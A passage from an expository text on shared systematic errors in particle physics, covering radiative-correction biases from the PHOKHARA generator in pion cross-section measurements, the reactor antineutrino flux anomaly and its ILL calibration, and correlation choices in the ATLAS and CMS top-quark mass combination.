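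$$\sigma_{\pi\pi} = \frac{dN}{dM}\,\frac{s}{2M\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{sel}}\,L}$$

where $dN/dM$ is the number of events per unit of pion-pair energy $M$, $L$ is the luminosity, and $H$ describes the emission of the photon. The acceptance $\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}$ and the selection efficiency $\varepsilon_{\text{sel}}$ are the fractions of events that the detector covers and that the analysis keeps. Physicists can obtain $H$ and both of these fractions from PHOKHARA, so a fault in the generator can enter the result in three places.

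The beams or the pions often emit further photons. PHOKHARA calculates the process to next-to-leading order, one step beyond the simplest calculation, so it includes events with one extra photon but none with two. Largely for this reason, its developers put its accuracy at 0.5 percent, and according to Budassi and colleagues the experiments quote this figure as a systematic error. PHOKHARA's inaccuracy was therefore a shared error that the experiments listed, like the uncertainty in the BHLUMI prediction at LEP.

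The experiments disagreed despite using the same generator. Near the rho peak, KLOE's cross-section was about 2 percent lower than the one BABAR published in 2009, and CMD-3's was higher than both. Davier and colleagues calculated that KLOE's result between 0.6 and 0.975 GeV was 3.0 standard deviations below BABAR's and 5.1 below CMD-3's.

### BABAR's count of the extra photons

Lees and colleagues tested PHOKHARA in 2023 by counting the extra photons in BABAR's full data set. They selected events with one photon above 4 GeV and either two muons or two pions. Many of the extra photons escaped undetected down the beam pipe, so the physicists inferred them from the missing energy and momentum, assuming they travelled exactly along one of the beams. They counted an extra photon if its energy was above 0.2 GeV, but for most events with two extra photons they lowered the threshold for the weaker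 one to 0.1 GeV.

| Extra photons | Share of muon events | Share of pion events | Data divided by PHOKHARA (muons, pions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None above the limit | 77.2% | 78.4% | |
| One from the beams, at a small angle | 14.7% | 14.0% | 0.76, 0.75 |
| One from the beams, at a large angle | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0.96, 0.98 |
| One from the muons or pions | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.86, 0.76 |
| Two | 3.5% | 3.4% | Absent from PHOKHARA |

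At small angles, the data contained about a quarter fewer photons than PHOKHARA predicted, so the generator produced about a third too many. For all single extra photons together, Davier and colleagues give an excess of 25 percent. (Some accounts, including Polat (2024), in *Measurement of hadronic cross sections via initial state radiation at BABAR*, use the figure of 25 percent for the small-angle photons too, although there it is the shortfall in the data relative to PHOKHARA.)

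The assumption that the unseen photons travelled exactly along a beam could have caused a false discrepancy. To test this, the BABAR physicists calculated each photon's energy and angle from the two tracks and the direction of the main photon, without assuming where the extra photon had gone. The excess at small angles remained. They also repeated the comparison with AfkQed, a generator that treats extra photons more approximately but allows for more than one. AfkQed matched the data reasonably well. Since both sets of simulated events went through the same Geant4 model of the detector, a fault in that model is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

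Some of the apparent single photons were two photons from the same beam. The BABAR physicists used events with one photon along each beam to estimate how often this happened. After they subtracted these cases, the energies of the single photons followed PHOKHARA's prediction more closely, but the rate was still more than 20 percent too low.

Belle II later found a similar excess in events with three pions. *New BaBar studies of high-order radiation and the new landscape* (2024) describes this as independent confirmation of the problem. The Belle II result is stronger evidence than a second BABAR analysis would have been, because Belle II has its own detector and accelerator, though both experiments use Geant4. The Belle II physicists assigned the generator an uncertainty of 1.2 percent, more than twice the usual 0.5 percent.

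### How the event selection changes the effect

A 25 percent excess of extra photons changes the pion cross-section by less than 25 percent. In the calculation, real extra photons add events, while quantum corrections without a detectable extra photon remove almost as many. For muon pairs under BABAR's conditions, Davier and colleagues found that extra photons above 50 MeV add about 37 percent to the simplest prediction and the other corrections subtract 39 percent, so the total changes by only 1.7 percent.

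An experiment that accepts events with any number of extra photons needs the generator mostly to calculate the small sum of the negative and positive corrections. An experiment that rejects events with an extra photon keeps the negative correction but loses most of the positive one, so its physicists must use the generator to calculate how many events they have lost.

BABAR's very loose selection includes events with extra photons. The BABAR physicists measure in the data how many of these events fail the selection, so they need PHOKHARA only to calculate which particles enter the region the detector covers. They also divide the number of pion pairs by the number of muon pairs. The beams emit photons in the same way in both cases, so most of any remaining error cancels. Lees and colleagues estimated that PHOKHARA's faults biased BABAR's earlier pion measurement by only 0.03 percent, compared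 with a systematic uncertainty of 0.5 percent.

KLOE's 2008 measurement depends much more on the generator. KLOE detected the two pions but not the main photon, which had to be within 15 degrees of the beams. To separate pions from muons and other background, KLOE calculated a mass for the two particles, assuming there was only one photon. An extra photon on the same side as the main one hardly affects this calculation, because the two together look like a single photon. If the extra photon goes the opposite way, the calculated mass is too high, and only about 25 percent of such events pass the selection.

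Davier and colleagues used these figures to estimate the loss from events with two extra photons. They assumed that such events make up 3.5 percent of the total at KLOE, as at BABAR. Each extra photon can go to either side, so three of the four combinations have at least one photon opposite the main one. The selection loses 75 percent of these events:

$$3.5\% \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.75 = 2.0\%$$

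Because PHOKHARA does not generate such events, the KLOE physicists would not have corrected for this loss, and their cross-section would be 2.0 percent too low.

However, the full bias depends on why PHOKHARA produces too many single extra photons. Its next-to-leading-order calculation may contain a mistake. Alternatively, the calculation may be correct to that order, and the quantum corrections that go with two-photon emission may reduce the number of events with one extra photon. Davier and colleagues considered the second explanation more natural but thought the truth probably lay in between. They estimated the bias for both cases:

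| Measurement | Treatment of extra photons | Bias if PHOKHARA's one-photon calculation is wrong | Bias if only the next order is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLOE 2008 | Rejects most events with an extra photon opposite the main one | About 1% too low at the rho peak | 0.8% too low at the rho peak |
| KLOE 2010 | Detects the main photon; rejects extra photons on either side | Larger than for KLOE 2008 | None |
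| BESIII | Rejects 92% of events with an extra photon above 50 MeV | Up to 3.2% too low, perhaps partly cancelled by the one-photon excess | None |

Davier and colleagues warn that these numbers "cannot be taken at face value". They simulated simplified detectors and assumed the two-photon rate is the same at all three accelerators. Only the KLOE and BESIII collaborations can do the full calculation. Four of the five authors are also members of BABAR, whose result looks more credible if KLOE's is too low. That is no reason to dismiss the estimates, but it would be useful for physicists from another experiment to repeat them.

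The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Davier and colleagues simulated KLOE's 2008 conditions with another generator, KKMC, and their results implied that the published cross-sections were too high instead of too low, again by more than the quoted uncertainty.

KLOE's 2012 measurement used the ratio of pions to muons, as BABAR does, but the KLOE physicists selected the two kinds of event differently, so the errors don't fully cancel. They also compared their muon data with PHOKHARA and found agreement within an uncertainty of 1 percent. Davier and colleagues estimate that the missing two-photon events alone would shift the muon result by 2.6 percent. The comparison should have revealed a shift that large, unless PHOKHARA's excess of single photons cancelled most of it. If only the next order is missing, the shift is 0.9 percent, which is too small for this comparison to have detected.

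### Replies and newer calculations

Before the BABAR study, PHOKHARA's developers had argued that radiative corrections could not explain the disagreement between experiments. *Standard Model radiative corrections in the pion form factor measurements* (Campanario, Czyż and colleagues, 2019) calculated the last next-to-leading-order terms missing from the program. Some describe additional radiation from the pions, and others describe the exchange of two photons between the beam particles and the pions. For KLOE's 2008 selection, each kind of term changed the result by less than 0.1 percent between 0.6 and 0.9 GeV. For the 2010 selection, the combined change was at most 0.5 percent in this range and about 0.2 percent near the rho peak. For BABAR and BESIII, the terms were below 0.1 percent. These changes are all much smaller than the 2 percent gap between KLOE and BABAR.

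The pion terms depend on a model of the pion, but Campanario and colleagues point out that even a 50 percent error in them would make little difference. Since then, *Next-to-leading order corrections to radiative pion pair production via dispersion relations* (2026) has revisited this part of the calculation using dispersion relations, and *Structure-dependent radiative corrections to $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-\gamma$ in the GVMD approach* (2026) has done so using a model of the pion's structure.

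The 2019 argument is convincing for the terms it covers, but it doesn't include a new calculation of events with two extra photons. For those, Campanario and colleagues relied on earlier estimates that the missing corrections were at most 0.3 percent. This figure is compatible with BABAR's two-photon rate of 3.4 percent, because most of the effect of real photons cancels in the total cross-section and fails to cancel only when an experiment rejects some of the events. Davier and colleagues write that the published tests of PHOKHARA dealt with the total cross-section at each pion-pair energy, and that they knew of no test of how accurately it models the extra photons that a selection removes.

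*Radiative corrections and Monte Carlo tools for low-energy hadronic cross sections* (Aliberti, Beltrame and colleagues, 2024) compared several generators using the same inputs and event selections. The cross-sections agreed to about 0.1 percent, but quantities sensitive to extra photons differed by several percent. Close agreement on a total cross-section is therefore weak evidence that a generator is accurate enough for an analysis with restrictive event selections.

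Two newer programs account for more than one extra photon. A new version of the generator BABAYAGA, by Budassi and colleagues, combines a next-to-leading-order calculation with a photon shower similar to the gluon showers in Pythia and Herwig. *Soft-photon resummation for low-energy $e^+e^-$ colliders* (Dave, Flower and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which sums the effects of any number of low-energy photons. Its cross-sections agree with BABAYAGA's to about 0.1 percent but differ from KKMC's by up to 2 percent.

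The agreement with BABAYAGA doesn't settle how large the bias at KLOE is, because the method of Dave and colleagues leaves out some effects of energetic photons that travel close to the beams. BABAR found the largest discrepancy for these photons. Theorists are working on a complete calculation to the next order for PHOKHARA, which should help. The next release will also include the low-energy photon calculation, so future users will share these improvements and any mistakes in them.

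### BABAR's new measurement

In November 2026, BABAR published a second measurement of the pion cross-section, *A New Precise Measurement of the $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026). It used about twice as much data as the 2009 measurement and a different method to distinguish pions from muons. The earlier analysis identified the particles one by one from their signals in the detector. The new one used the angle between each particle and the main photon, measured in a frame that moves with the particle pair. Energetic muons tend to travel along the photon's direction, and pions rarely do. The physicists fitted the observed angles with a mixture of these two patterns to count pions and muons without identifying individual particles.

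Despite faults in PHOKHARA, the later analysis used it to simulate the pion and muon events, whereas the 2009 analysis had used AfkQed. As before, the analysis accepted events with extra photons and took the ratio of pion to muon events. Correcting for PHOKHARA's faults changed the muon acceptance by less than 0.05 percent across the energy range. The ratio also removed a larger error in the detector simulation, which had underestimated the loss of main photons by 1.21 percent.

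To avoid steering the result towards an expected value, the physicists worked with six hidden correction factors until they had finished their checks. They first revealed the muon result, which was 0.8 percent below the prediction from quantum electrodynamics, with an uncertainty of 0.69 percent. They then revealed the pion result. The pion contribution to the muon anomaly between 0.3 and 1.4 GeV, in units of $10^{-10}$, was:

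| BABAR result | Contribution | Statistical uncertainty | Systematic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 513.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 2026 | 525.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Combined | 517.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

BABAR's new value is about two standard deviations above the old one. Over the energy range that CMD-3 covers, BABAR's new measurement gives 520.7 and CMD-3 gives 520.3, each with an uncertainty of 4 to 5. They agree less well near 0.73 GeV, where CMD-3's cross-section is about 2.5 percent higher. The overall agreement is still useful evidence against KLOE's lower values, because CMD-3 changed its beam energy and so did not need a simulation of radiative return to extract its result.

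The two BABAR results share a detector and some of the methods for checking the trigger, particle tracks and background. Lees and colleagues estimated that this could produce a correlation of about 0.17 between the total uncertainties. The two results would then be equivalent to roughly 1.7 independent measurements, by the formula for the effective number of results.

The new analysis also had an error that other experiments did not share, and it was larger than most of the effects attributed to PHOKHARA. The final cross-section near the rho peak is about 2 percent higher than in the preliminary results BABAR showed in 2025. Corrections to the estimated efficiency for finding pion tracks, needed mainly because of a bookkeeping mistake, account for 1.6 percentage points of the increase. The hidden factors could not prevent this mistake because they only stop physicists from adjusting an analysis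 to fit an expected answer.

### Disagreement between users of one generator

PHOKHARA's effect on BABAR is close to zero, so almost all of the bias in KLOE's result should appear in the difference between the two. If PHOKHARA had shifted every result equally, the shift would have cancelled out of all the comparisons, as luminosity errors nearly did at LEP. Davier and colleagues estimate the bias in KLOE's 2008 result at 0.8 to 1 percent near the rho peak, which would explain somewhat less than half of the 2 percent gap.

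CMD-3's result also differs by 2.8 standard deviations from that of CMD-2, an earlier experiment by the same collaboration, and both changed the beam energy instead of using radiative return. BABAR's two results differ by about 2 percent near the peak, although PHOKHARA's faults hardly affect either. The generator therefore can't be the only source of the disagreements, and correcting it may not make all the experiments agree.

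The shared generator affects how much weight the results deserve even when they agree. KLOE and BESIII both reject many events with extra photons and rely on PHOKHARA to correct for the loss, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the correction is right. Agreement between either of them and BABAR or CMD-3 is a better test. Physicists who average the results also need to treat the generator error as correlated but different in size for each experiment, which a common uncertainty of 0.5 percent doesn't do.

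A single experiment can test the generator by loosening its selection to accept more events with extra photons. If the generator is accurate, the measured cross-section should stay the same. Davier and colleagues think BESIII could adopt BABAR's loose selection fairly easily, because it detects the main photon and can measure many of the extra ones. This would be harder for KLOE. In its 2008 and 2012 analyses, the main photon escaped undetected, which leaves too little information to reconstruct an extra one. KLOE's photons also have such low energies that radiation from the beams is difficult to distinguish from radiation from the pions.

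## The reactor antineutrino flux prediction

Physicists who count antineutrinos near nuclear reactors have long compared their counts with a prediction based on one set of electron measurements from the 1980s. A 2011 recalculation raised this prediction, so 19 published results that had roughly matched it were then about 6 percent below it on average. Some physicists took the deficit as a sign of a new type of neutrino. Others suspected that the electron measurements were wrong, and several groups have since tested them.

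### Predicting the count

When a nucleus splits in a reactor, the fragments have too many neutrons. They undergo beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. Nearly all the antineutrinos come from the fission of four isotopes: uranium-235, uranium-238, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241. A few antineutrinos hit protons in a nearby detector, and each collision produces a positron and a neutron that the detector can register.

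If the antineutrinos don't change type on the way, the expected number of events in a time $t$ is

$$N = \frac{W}{\bar{E}}\,\frac{N_p\,\varepsilon\,t}{4\pi L^2}\,\sum_i f_i\,\sigma_i$$

Here $W$ is the reactor's thermal power and $\bar{E}$ the average energy per fission, so $W/\bar{E}$ is the number of fissions per second. $N_p$ is the number of protons in the detector, $\varepsilon$ its efficiency and $L$ its distance from the reactor. The fraction of fissions from isotope $i$ is $f_i$. The yield $\sigma_i$ is the number of antineutrinos per fission of that isotope, multiplied by their average cross-section for interacting with a proton. Each collaboration determines its own distance, efficiency and number of protons, but the yields come from a common calculation.

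The yields are hard to calculate because fission leads to thousands of different beta decays, many of them poorly measured. In the 1980s physicists at the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), a research centre in Grenoble, instead measured the electrons emitted in these decays. They put thin foils of uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 into a reactor, where neutrons split some of the nuclei. According to Mumm (2021), the electrons travelled about 13 metres to a magnetic spectrometer, which measured their energies.

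In a single beta decay that releases an energy $E_0$, the electron and antineutrino share this energy almost completely:

$$E_\nu = E_0 - E_e$$

The electron and antineutrino from a single decay share a fixed energy $E_0$, so the antineutrino spectrum is roughly a mirror image of the electron spectrum. To convert the total electron spectrum, physicists fitted it with about 30 imaginary decays with different values of $E_0$, converted each one and added up the results. Uranium-238 needs faster neutrons to fission than the ILL reactor supplied, so they used the summation method for it, which adds up the spectra of all the decays listed in nuclear databases.

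### The 2011 recalculation

Mueller and colleagues replaced many of the imaginary decays with real ones from the databases, and Huber refined the conversion. The resulting Huber-Mueller prediction used the same ILL electron spectra as the old one but was about 3 percent higher. Part of the increase came from better corrections to the theory of beta decay, and part from better values for the charges of the decaying nuclei.

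*The Reactor Antineutrino Anomaly* (Mention, Fechner and colleagues, 2011) applied the new prediction to 19 results from detectors within 100 metres of a reactor. The average ratio of measured to predicted events fell from 0.976 ± 0.024 to 0.943 ± 0.023, and the number of ratios below 1 rose from 11 to 18. The results agreed with each other, with a chi-squared of 19.6 when about 18 would be typical, but, as at LEP, their agreement did not test the input they shared.

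Mention and colleagues allowed for such an error by assigning a 2.0 percent uncertainty to the normalisation of the ILL spectra (the number of electrons per fission) and treating it as fully correlated among all 19 results. It accounts for most of the 0.023 uncertainty in the average, and everything else together contributes only a little over 0.01. More experiments of the same kind would therefore have reduced the uncertainty very little.

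They considered three explanations: a wrong prediction, a bias common to the detectors, or a real loss of antineutrinos. They thought a common bias unlikely because the experiments had used different detection techniques and calibration sources. A real loss could occur if antineutrinos turned into an unknown type of neutrino. The LEP experiments had found only three light types that feel the weak force, so a fourth would have to be sterile, meaning that it doesn't feel this force. The probability that an antineutrino keeps its type over a distance $L$ in metres is

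$$P = 1 - \sin^2 2\theta\,\sin^2\!\left(1.27\,\frac{\Delta m^2 L}{E}\right)$$

where $\theta$ describes how strongly the two types mix, $E$ is the energy in MeV, and $\Delta m^2$ is the difference between the squares of their masses in eV². With a $\Delta m^2$ of 1 eV² and an energy of 4 MeV, the probability first reaches its minimum after about 5 metres. Further away, oscillations at different energies blur together and the average becomes $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2 2\theta$. A deficit of 5.7 percent then requires a $\sin^2 2\theta$ of about 0.11.

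### Changing fuel at Daya Bay and RENO

A sterile neutrino would remove the same fraction of antineutrinos from every isotope, whereas an error in one ILL spectrum would mainly affect the prediction for one isotope. The Daya Bay experiment in southern China could distinguish these cases because uranium-235 burns up and plutonium builds up as reactor fuel is used.

An, Balantekin and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Reactor Antineutrino Flux and Spectrum at Daya Bay*, used 2.2 million events from four detectors near six reactor cores. Over 1,230 days, the share of fissions from plutonium-239 varied between 25 and 35 percent. The average fuel and the Huber-Mueller yields, in units of $10^{-43}$ cm² per fission, were:

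| Isotope | Share of fissions | Predicted yield | Share of predicted events | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 57.1% | 6.69 | 61% | 6.17 ± 0.17 |
| Uranium-238 | 7.6% | 10.10 | 12% | |
| Plutonium-239 | 29.9% | 4.40 | 21% | 4.27 ± 0.26 |
| Plutonium-241 | 5.4% | 6.03 | 5% | |

As plutonium-239 rose by 10 percentage points, uranium-235 fell by 12, and plutonium-241 made up most of the difference. With the predicted yields, the total should have fallen by

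$$0.12 \times 6.69 - 0.10 \times 4.40 - 0.02 \times 6.03 = 0.24$$

The measured fall was 0.186 ± 0.018. A sterile neutrino that removed about 5 percent of all antineutrinos would reduce the predicted fall only to 0.23. *Neutrino Physics with Reactors* (2018) reports that the data disfavoured an equal deficit for all isotopes at 2.8 standard deviations.

The measured uranium-235 yield was 7.8 percent below the prediction, while plutonium-239 agreed within its larger uncertainty. Since uranium-235 supplies 61 percent of the predicted events, its shortfall alone would lower the total by 4.8 percent, enough to explain almost the whole anomaly. Mention and colleagues had argued that no single isotope could be responsible, because reactors with nearly pure uranium-235 fuel showed a similar deficit to those with mixed fuel. But if uranium-235 alone were responsible, the two deficits would differ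 by only 3 percentage points, less than the uncertainty of any of the older pure-uranium results.

An advantage of this method is that errors in a detector's efficiency affect the count equally at every stage of the fuel cycle. It still depends on the power plant's figures for fuel composition, to which the collaboration assigned a 5 percent uncertainty. The RENO experiment in South Korea used the same method and obtained similar results. *Analysis of the Daya Bay Reactor Antineutrino Flux Changes with Fuel Burnup* (2017) traced the discrepancy to the ratio of the uranium-235 and plutonium-239 electron spectra measured at the ILL.

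### The Kurchatov measurement

To find the number of electrons per fission, the ILL physicists had to know how many neutrons passed through each foil. An error in the neutron count would change the height of the spectrum but not its shape. They measured the uranium-235 spectrum three times between 1981 and 1985. The shapes agreed within 1 percent, but the numbers of electrons per fission differed by several percent. In the final measurement, which became the standard, the reactor ran at 4 megawatts for the uranium and 57 megawatts for the calibration.

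Physicists at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow avoided this calibration by measuring uranium-235 and plutonium-239 at the same time in the same neutron beam. Kopeikin, Skorokhvatov and Titov (2021), in *Reevaluating reactor antineutrino spectra with new measurements*, give the ratio of the spectra as

$$R = \frac{\sigma_9}{\sigma_5}\,\frac{N_9}{N_5}\,\frac{n_5}{n_9}$$

where 5 and 9 stand for uranium-235 and plutonium-239, $\sigma$ is the fission cross-section, $N$ the number of nuclei in the foil and $n$ the number of electrons detected. The neutron flux cancels, which leaves a systematic uncertainty of about 0.5 percent. The ILL ratio was higher by a factor of 1.054 ± 0.002, almost constant between 2.5 and 7.5 MeV. A constant factor is what a normalisation error would produce.

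A ratio can't show which of its two parts is wrong. Kopeikin and colleagues attributed the whole error to uranium-235 because the results of the antineutrino experiments favoured that explanation, and they lowered its spectrum by 5.4 percent. They also had to lower the uranium-238 spectrum. Physicists in Garching had measured it separately in the meantime but had normalised it to the ILL's uranium-235 data, so the suspected error affected their measurement too.

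With these corrections, the ratio of measured to predicted events was 1.007 ± 0.031 for Daya Bay and 1.012 ± 0.043 for STEREO, an experiment at the ILL's own reactor. Results from these two experiments had guided the choice to correct uranium, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the correction than it would otherwise be. In *Reactor antineutrino anomaly in light of recent flux model refinements*, Giunti, Li and colleagues (2021) concluded that the new predictions led to a "plausible robust demise" of the anomaly, but cautioned that no independent experiment had confirmed the Kurchatov ratio. If the ILL's plutonium spectrum was too low instead, they noted, the anomaly would grow.

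### The lead-207 cross-section

The ILL error may come from the nuclear data used in the calibration. The ILL physicists measured the neutron flux with targets whose neutron-capture probabilities they believed they knew. After a capture, some nuclei emit an electron of known energy, which the spectrometer can count. The targets contained indium-115 and lead-207 for the uranium-235 measurement, and indium-115 and gold-197 for the plutonium-239 measurement.

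Sonzogni, Lorek and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of decay heat measurements*, checked the calibration cross-sections that the ILL group used. All were close to modern values except the one for neutron capture by lead-207. The group had used 712 millibarns, a figure that goes back to a 1963 conference paper, while the latest evaluation gives 647. In 2011, Mention and colleagues had written that all the calibration cross-sections agreed with published values within their errors.

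If physicists overestimate the capture cross-section, they need fewer neutrons to explain the captures they see. They therefore underestimate the neutron flux and the number of fissions, and overestimate the number of electrons per fission. If lead had been the only calibration target, the uranium-235 spectrum would be 10 percent too high. The indium would have reduced the error, but Sonzogni and colleagues could not work out by how much.

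This explanation is consistent with the uranium-235 spectrum being wrong and the plutonium-239 spectrum being right, because the plutonium-239 calibration didn't use lead. But the ILL group also used lead to calibrate the plutonium-241 measurement, so that spectrum may need correcting too. Sonzogni and colleagues looked for further evidence in electron measurements that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had made in the 1970s to study reactor accidents. In those data, the ratio of uranium-235 to plutonium-239 agreed better with the Kurchatov value than with the ILL one. However, an antineutrino spectrum derived in 1981 from the same uranium data agrees well with Huber's higher prediction. Sonzogni and colleagues concluded that a new measurement of the electron spectra was needed.

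### The excess near 5 MeV

In 2014 RENO, Daya Bay and the French experiment Double Chooz found another disagreement with the prediction, an excess of events in which the positron signal had an energy of about 5 MeV. *Measurement of the Reactor Antineutrino Flux and Spectrum at Daya Bay* (2015) puts the excess at about 10 percent of events between 4 and 6 MeV. A normalisation error changes a spectrum by the same percentage at every energy, so the Kurchatov correction can't remove this bump.

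One explanation is that the conversion uses the wrong spectral shapes for some decays. It treats them as "allowed" decays, which have a simple spectrum, but many of the important ones are "forbidden" decays, which are slower and can have a different spectrum. *First ab initio calculations of first-forbidden β transitions* (2026) calculated 20 forbidden decays from the forces between protons and neutrons. Their shapes move antineutrinos towards higher energies, which explains some of the bump for uranium-235. Earlier models with forbidden decays had also partly reproduced the bump, but they raised the predicted total flux, which made the overall deficit worse.

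*Reactor antineutrino shoulder explained by energy scale nonlinearities?* (Mention, 2017) proposes that a bias in the detectors could cause the distortion. Experiments infer a positron's energy from the light it produces, and the amount of light isn't exactly proportional to the energy. The number of events falls steeply above 4 MeV, so even a small energy error puts many events in the wrong part of the spectrum. Mention found that an error of about 1 percent, starting at 4 MeV, would reproduce the distortion at Daya Bay without contradicting its calibration data. He also found that the spectra of four experiments were incompatible, which is hard to explain with nuclear physics alone.

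Daya Bay, Double Chooz and RENO use similar scintillating liquids and calibration methods, so they could share such a bias. But *The antineutrino energy structure in reactor experiments* (2015) describes a check using the gamma rays released when carbon captures a neutron, which have a total energy of 5 MeV. The measured energy agreed with the simulation within 0.5 percent. All three collaborations also found no distortion in the decays of boron-12, another calibration source. These checks make a detector bias less likely, but they aren't conclusive because the liquid responds differently to gamma rays, electrons and positrons.

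### Near and far detectors

Daya Bay, RENO and Double Chooz were built mainly to measure how the three known types of neutrino mix, and the flux error had little effect on that measurement. The relevant $\Delta m^2$ is about 0.0025 eV², so the oscillation reaches its first minimum about 2 kilometres from the reactor. Even there, only a few percent of the antineutrinos disappear. Physicists with only one detector could easily mistake this loss for a 6 percent error in the prediction.

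The collaborations therefore built similar detectors at two or more distances. At Daya Bay, the two near halls had average distances of 560 and 600 metres, and the far hall 1,640 metres, according to *Antineutrino Energy Spectrum Unfolding Based on the Daya Bay Measurement* (2021). For one reactor and two identical detectors, the ratio of the counts is

$$\frac{N_{\text{far}}}{N_{\text{near}}} = \frac{L_{\text{near}}^2}{L_{\text{far}}^2}\,\frac{P_{\text{far}}}{P_{\text{near}}}$$

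The yields, the reactor power and any error common to the two detectors cancel when the counts are compared. Physicists want the detectors to share errors here because they are interested only in the difference between the counts. A little of the flux error remains because Daya Bay has six reactor cores and the halls receive antineutrinos from them in different proportions.

Experiments closer to reactors have used the same principle to look for sterile neutrinos. PROSPECT, at a research reactor in Tennessee, and STEREO compared measurements from different parts of their detectors, while DANSS in Russia moved its detector up and down beneath a reactor. *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* (2026) reports that reactor data exclude large ranges of mass and mixing but leave some possibilities open. Comparing distances cannot reveal oscillations that are too rapid for the detectors to resolve, because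 the sterile neutrino would then reduce every count by the same fraction, as a flux error would.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Comprehensive Measurement of the Reactor Antineutrino Spectrum and Flux at Daya Bay* (An, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a total yield of 5.84 ± 0.07 from all 4.7 million near-detector events, 5.0 percent below the Huber-Mueller prediction of 6.15. The measured yield agrees with the Kurchatov prediction of 5.90 ± 0.14 and with 5.92 ± 0.19 from a summation model that French physicists published in 2023. The summation model is a valuable check because it doesn't use the ILL spectra. But none of the predictions matches the measured energy spectrum.

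The Kurchatov correction lowers the prediction for Daya Bay by 4 percent, twice the shared uncertainty that Mention and colleagues had allowed in 2011. If the correction is right, physicists underestimated the error in the ILL normalisation, which they had already listed as shared. The full data also make it slightly less clear that only the uranium-235 prediction is wrong. The uranium-235 yield is still 8 percent below its Huber-Mueller value, but the plutonium-239 yield is now about 5 percent below its own value, with an uncertainty of 5 percent.

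Giunti, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Revival of the Reactor Antineutrino Anomaly*, reached a different conclusion from the French model. They compared four predictions with the results of 28 measurements, using slightly different calculations of the yields:

| Prediction | Method | Uranium-235 yield | Measured divided by predicted | Deviation from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber-Mueller, 2011 | Mainly conversion | 6.74 ± 0.17 | 0.934 | 2.6σ |
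| Estienne-Fallot, 2019 | Summation | 6.29 ± 0.32 | 0.960 | 1.2σ |
| Kurchatov, 2021 | Conversion | 6.41 ± 0.14 | 0.983 | 0.6σ |
| French model, 2023 | Summation | 6.25 ± 0.21 | 0.955 | 2.2σ |

The French model brings the anomaly back to 2.2 standard deviations, even though it has the lowest uranium-235 yield of the four models. That figure depends heavily on how the model's errors are correlated. Giunti and colleagues treated the errors in the four isotopes' yields as almost independent, as the model specifies, which makes the total prediction look more precise and the same deficit more significant. When they substituted the Kurchatov model's strongly correlated errors, the anomaly fell to 0.8 standard deviations.

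The same assumption may explain part of the disagreement with Daya Bay. For Daya Bay's fuel, the uncertainties in the table and those of the other isotopes combine to 0.13 if they are independent and 0.20 if they are fully correlated. An and colleagues quote 0.19. The central values also differ, because the yields that Giunti and colleagues use add up to about 6.02 instead of 5.92.

A sterile neutrino is a less attractive explanation than it was in 2011, but physicists haven't ruled it out or agreed on a flux model. A new measurement of the electron spectra with a precise count of fissions would test the Kurchatov correction directly. An and colleagues offer the antineutrino spectrum they measured at Daya Bay as an input for other experiments, such as JUNO in China. Experiments that use it don't depend on the ILL normalisation, but they share any error that Daya Bay's detectors introduced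 into the spectrum.

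## Correlations estimated when experiments combine their results

When collaborations combine their results, they have to decide how strongly each source of error is correlated between experiments. For the luminosity, ATLAS and CMS could calculate a correlation of about 0.1 from the parts of the calibration they share. Few other errors can be separated so clearly into shared and independent parts, so physicists rely on judgement and then test how much their choices affect the combined result. The mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, is a good example because most of its uncertainty is systematic and both collaborations rely on similar simulations.

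### Fifteen measurements of the top-quark mass

A top quark decays almost immediately into a W boson and a b quark, which produces a jet. The W boson decays into either two quarks, which produce two more jets, or a charged lepton and a neutrino. Physicists work out the mass of the top quark from the energies and directions of these products. In *Combination of measurements of the top quark mass* (2024), the ATLAS and CMS Collaborations combined six ATLAS and nine CMS measurements from collisions at 7 and 8 TeV.

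The measurements use almost entirely separate events, but all depend on simulation. To calibrate an analysis, physicists simulate top quarks with several different masses and see what the analysis gives for each. ATLAS simulated top-quark pairs with POWHEG and CMS used MadGraph, but both used PYTHIA 6 for the parton shower and hadronisation.

| | Mass (GeV) | Statistical uncertainty | Systematic uncertainty | Total |
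|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS alone | 172.71 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| CMS alone | 172.52 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Combined | 172.52 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The collaborations also fitted all 15 measurements with a separate mass for each experiment. This gave 172.72 ± 0.46 GeV for ATLAS and 172.37 ± 0.40 GeV for CMS, with a correlation of 0.15. The BLUE formula for two results gives ATLAS a weight of 0.42 and reproduces the combined value of 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. The uncertainty would be 0.30 GeV if the two results were independent and 0.35 GeV if the correlation were twice as large.

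### Giving each category a correlation

ATLAS and CMS break down their systematic uncertainties differently, so the physicists first sorted them into 25 common categories. They then gave each category that applies to both experiments a correlation strength of 0, 0.5 or 0.85. They didn't use 1 for any category because the experiments differ in so many ways. Their reasons for some of the choices were:

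| Category | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lepton energies and efficiencies | 0 | Each collaboration calibrates them with its own data, and the detectors differ |
| Jet energy resolution | 0 | Each collaboration measures it in its own data |
| Identification of b-quark jets | 0.5 | The methods and simulations are similar, but ATLAS also uses top-quark events |
| Hadronisation | 0.5 | The collaborations vary different parts of the simulation, with no clear match between them |
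| Energy of b-quark jets | 0.85 | Both collaborations estimate the error by comparing simulations |
| Parton distribution functions | 0.85 | The uncertainty comes mainly from the data used to fit the functions |

To get the overall correlation between two measurements, physicists add up the contributions from all the categories:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}\sum_k \rho_k\,a_{ik}\,a_{jk}$$

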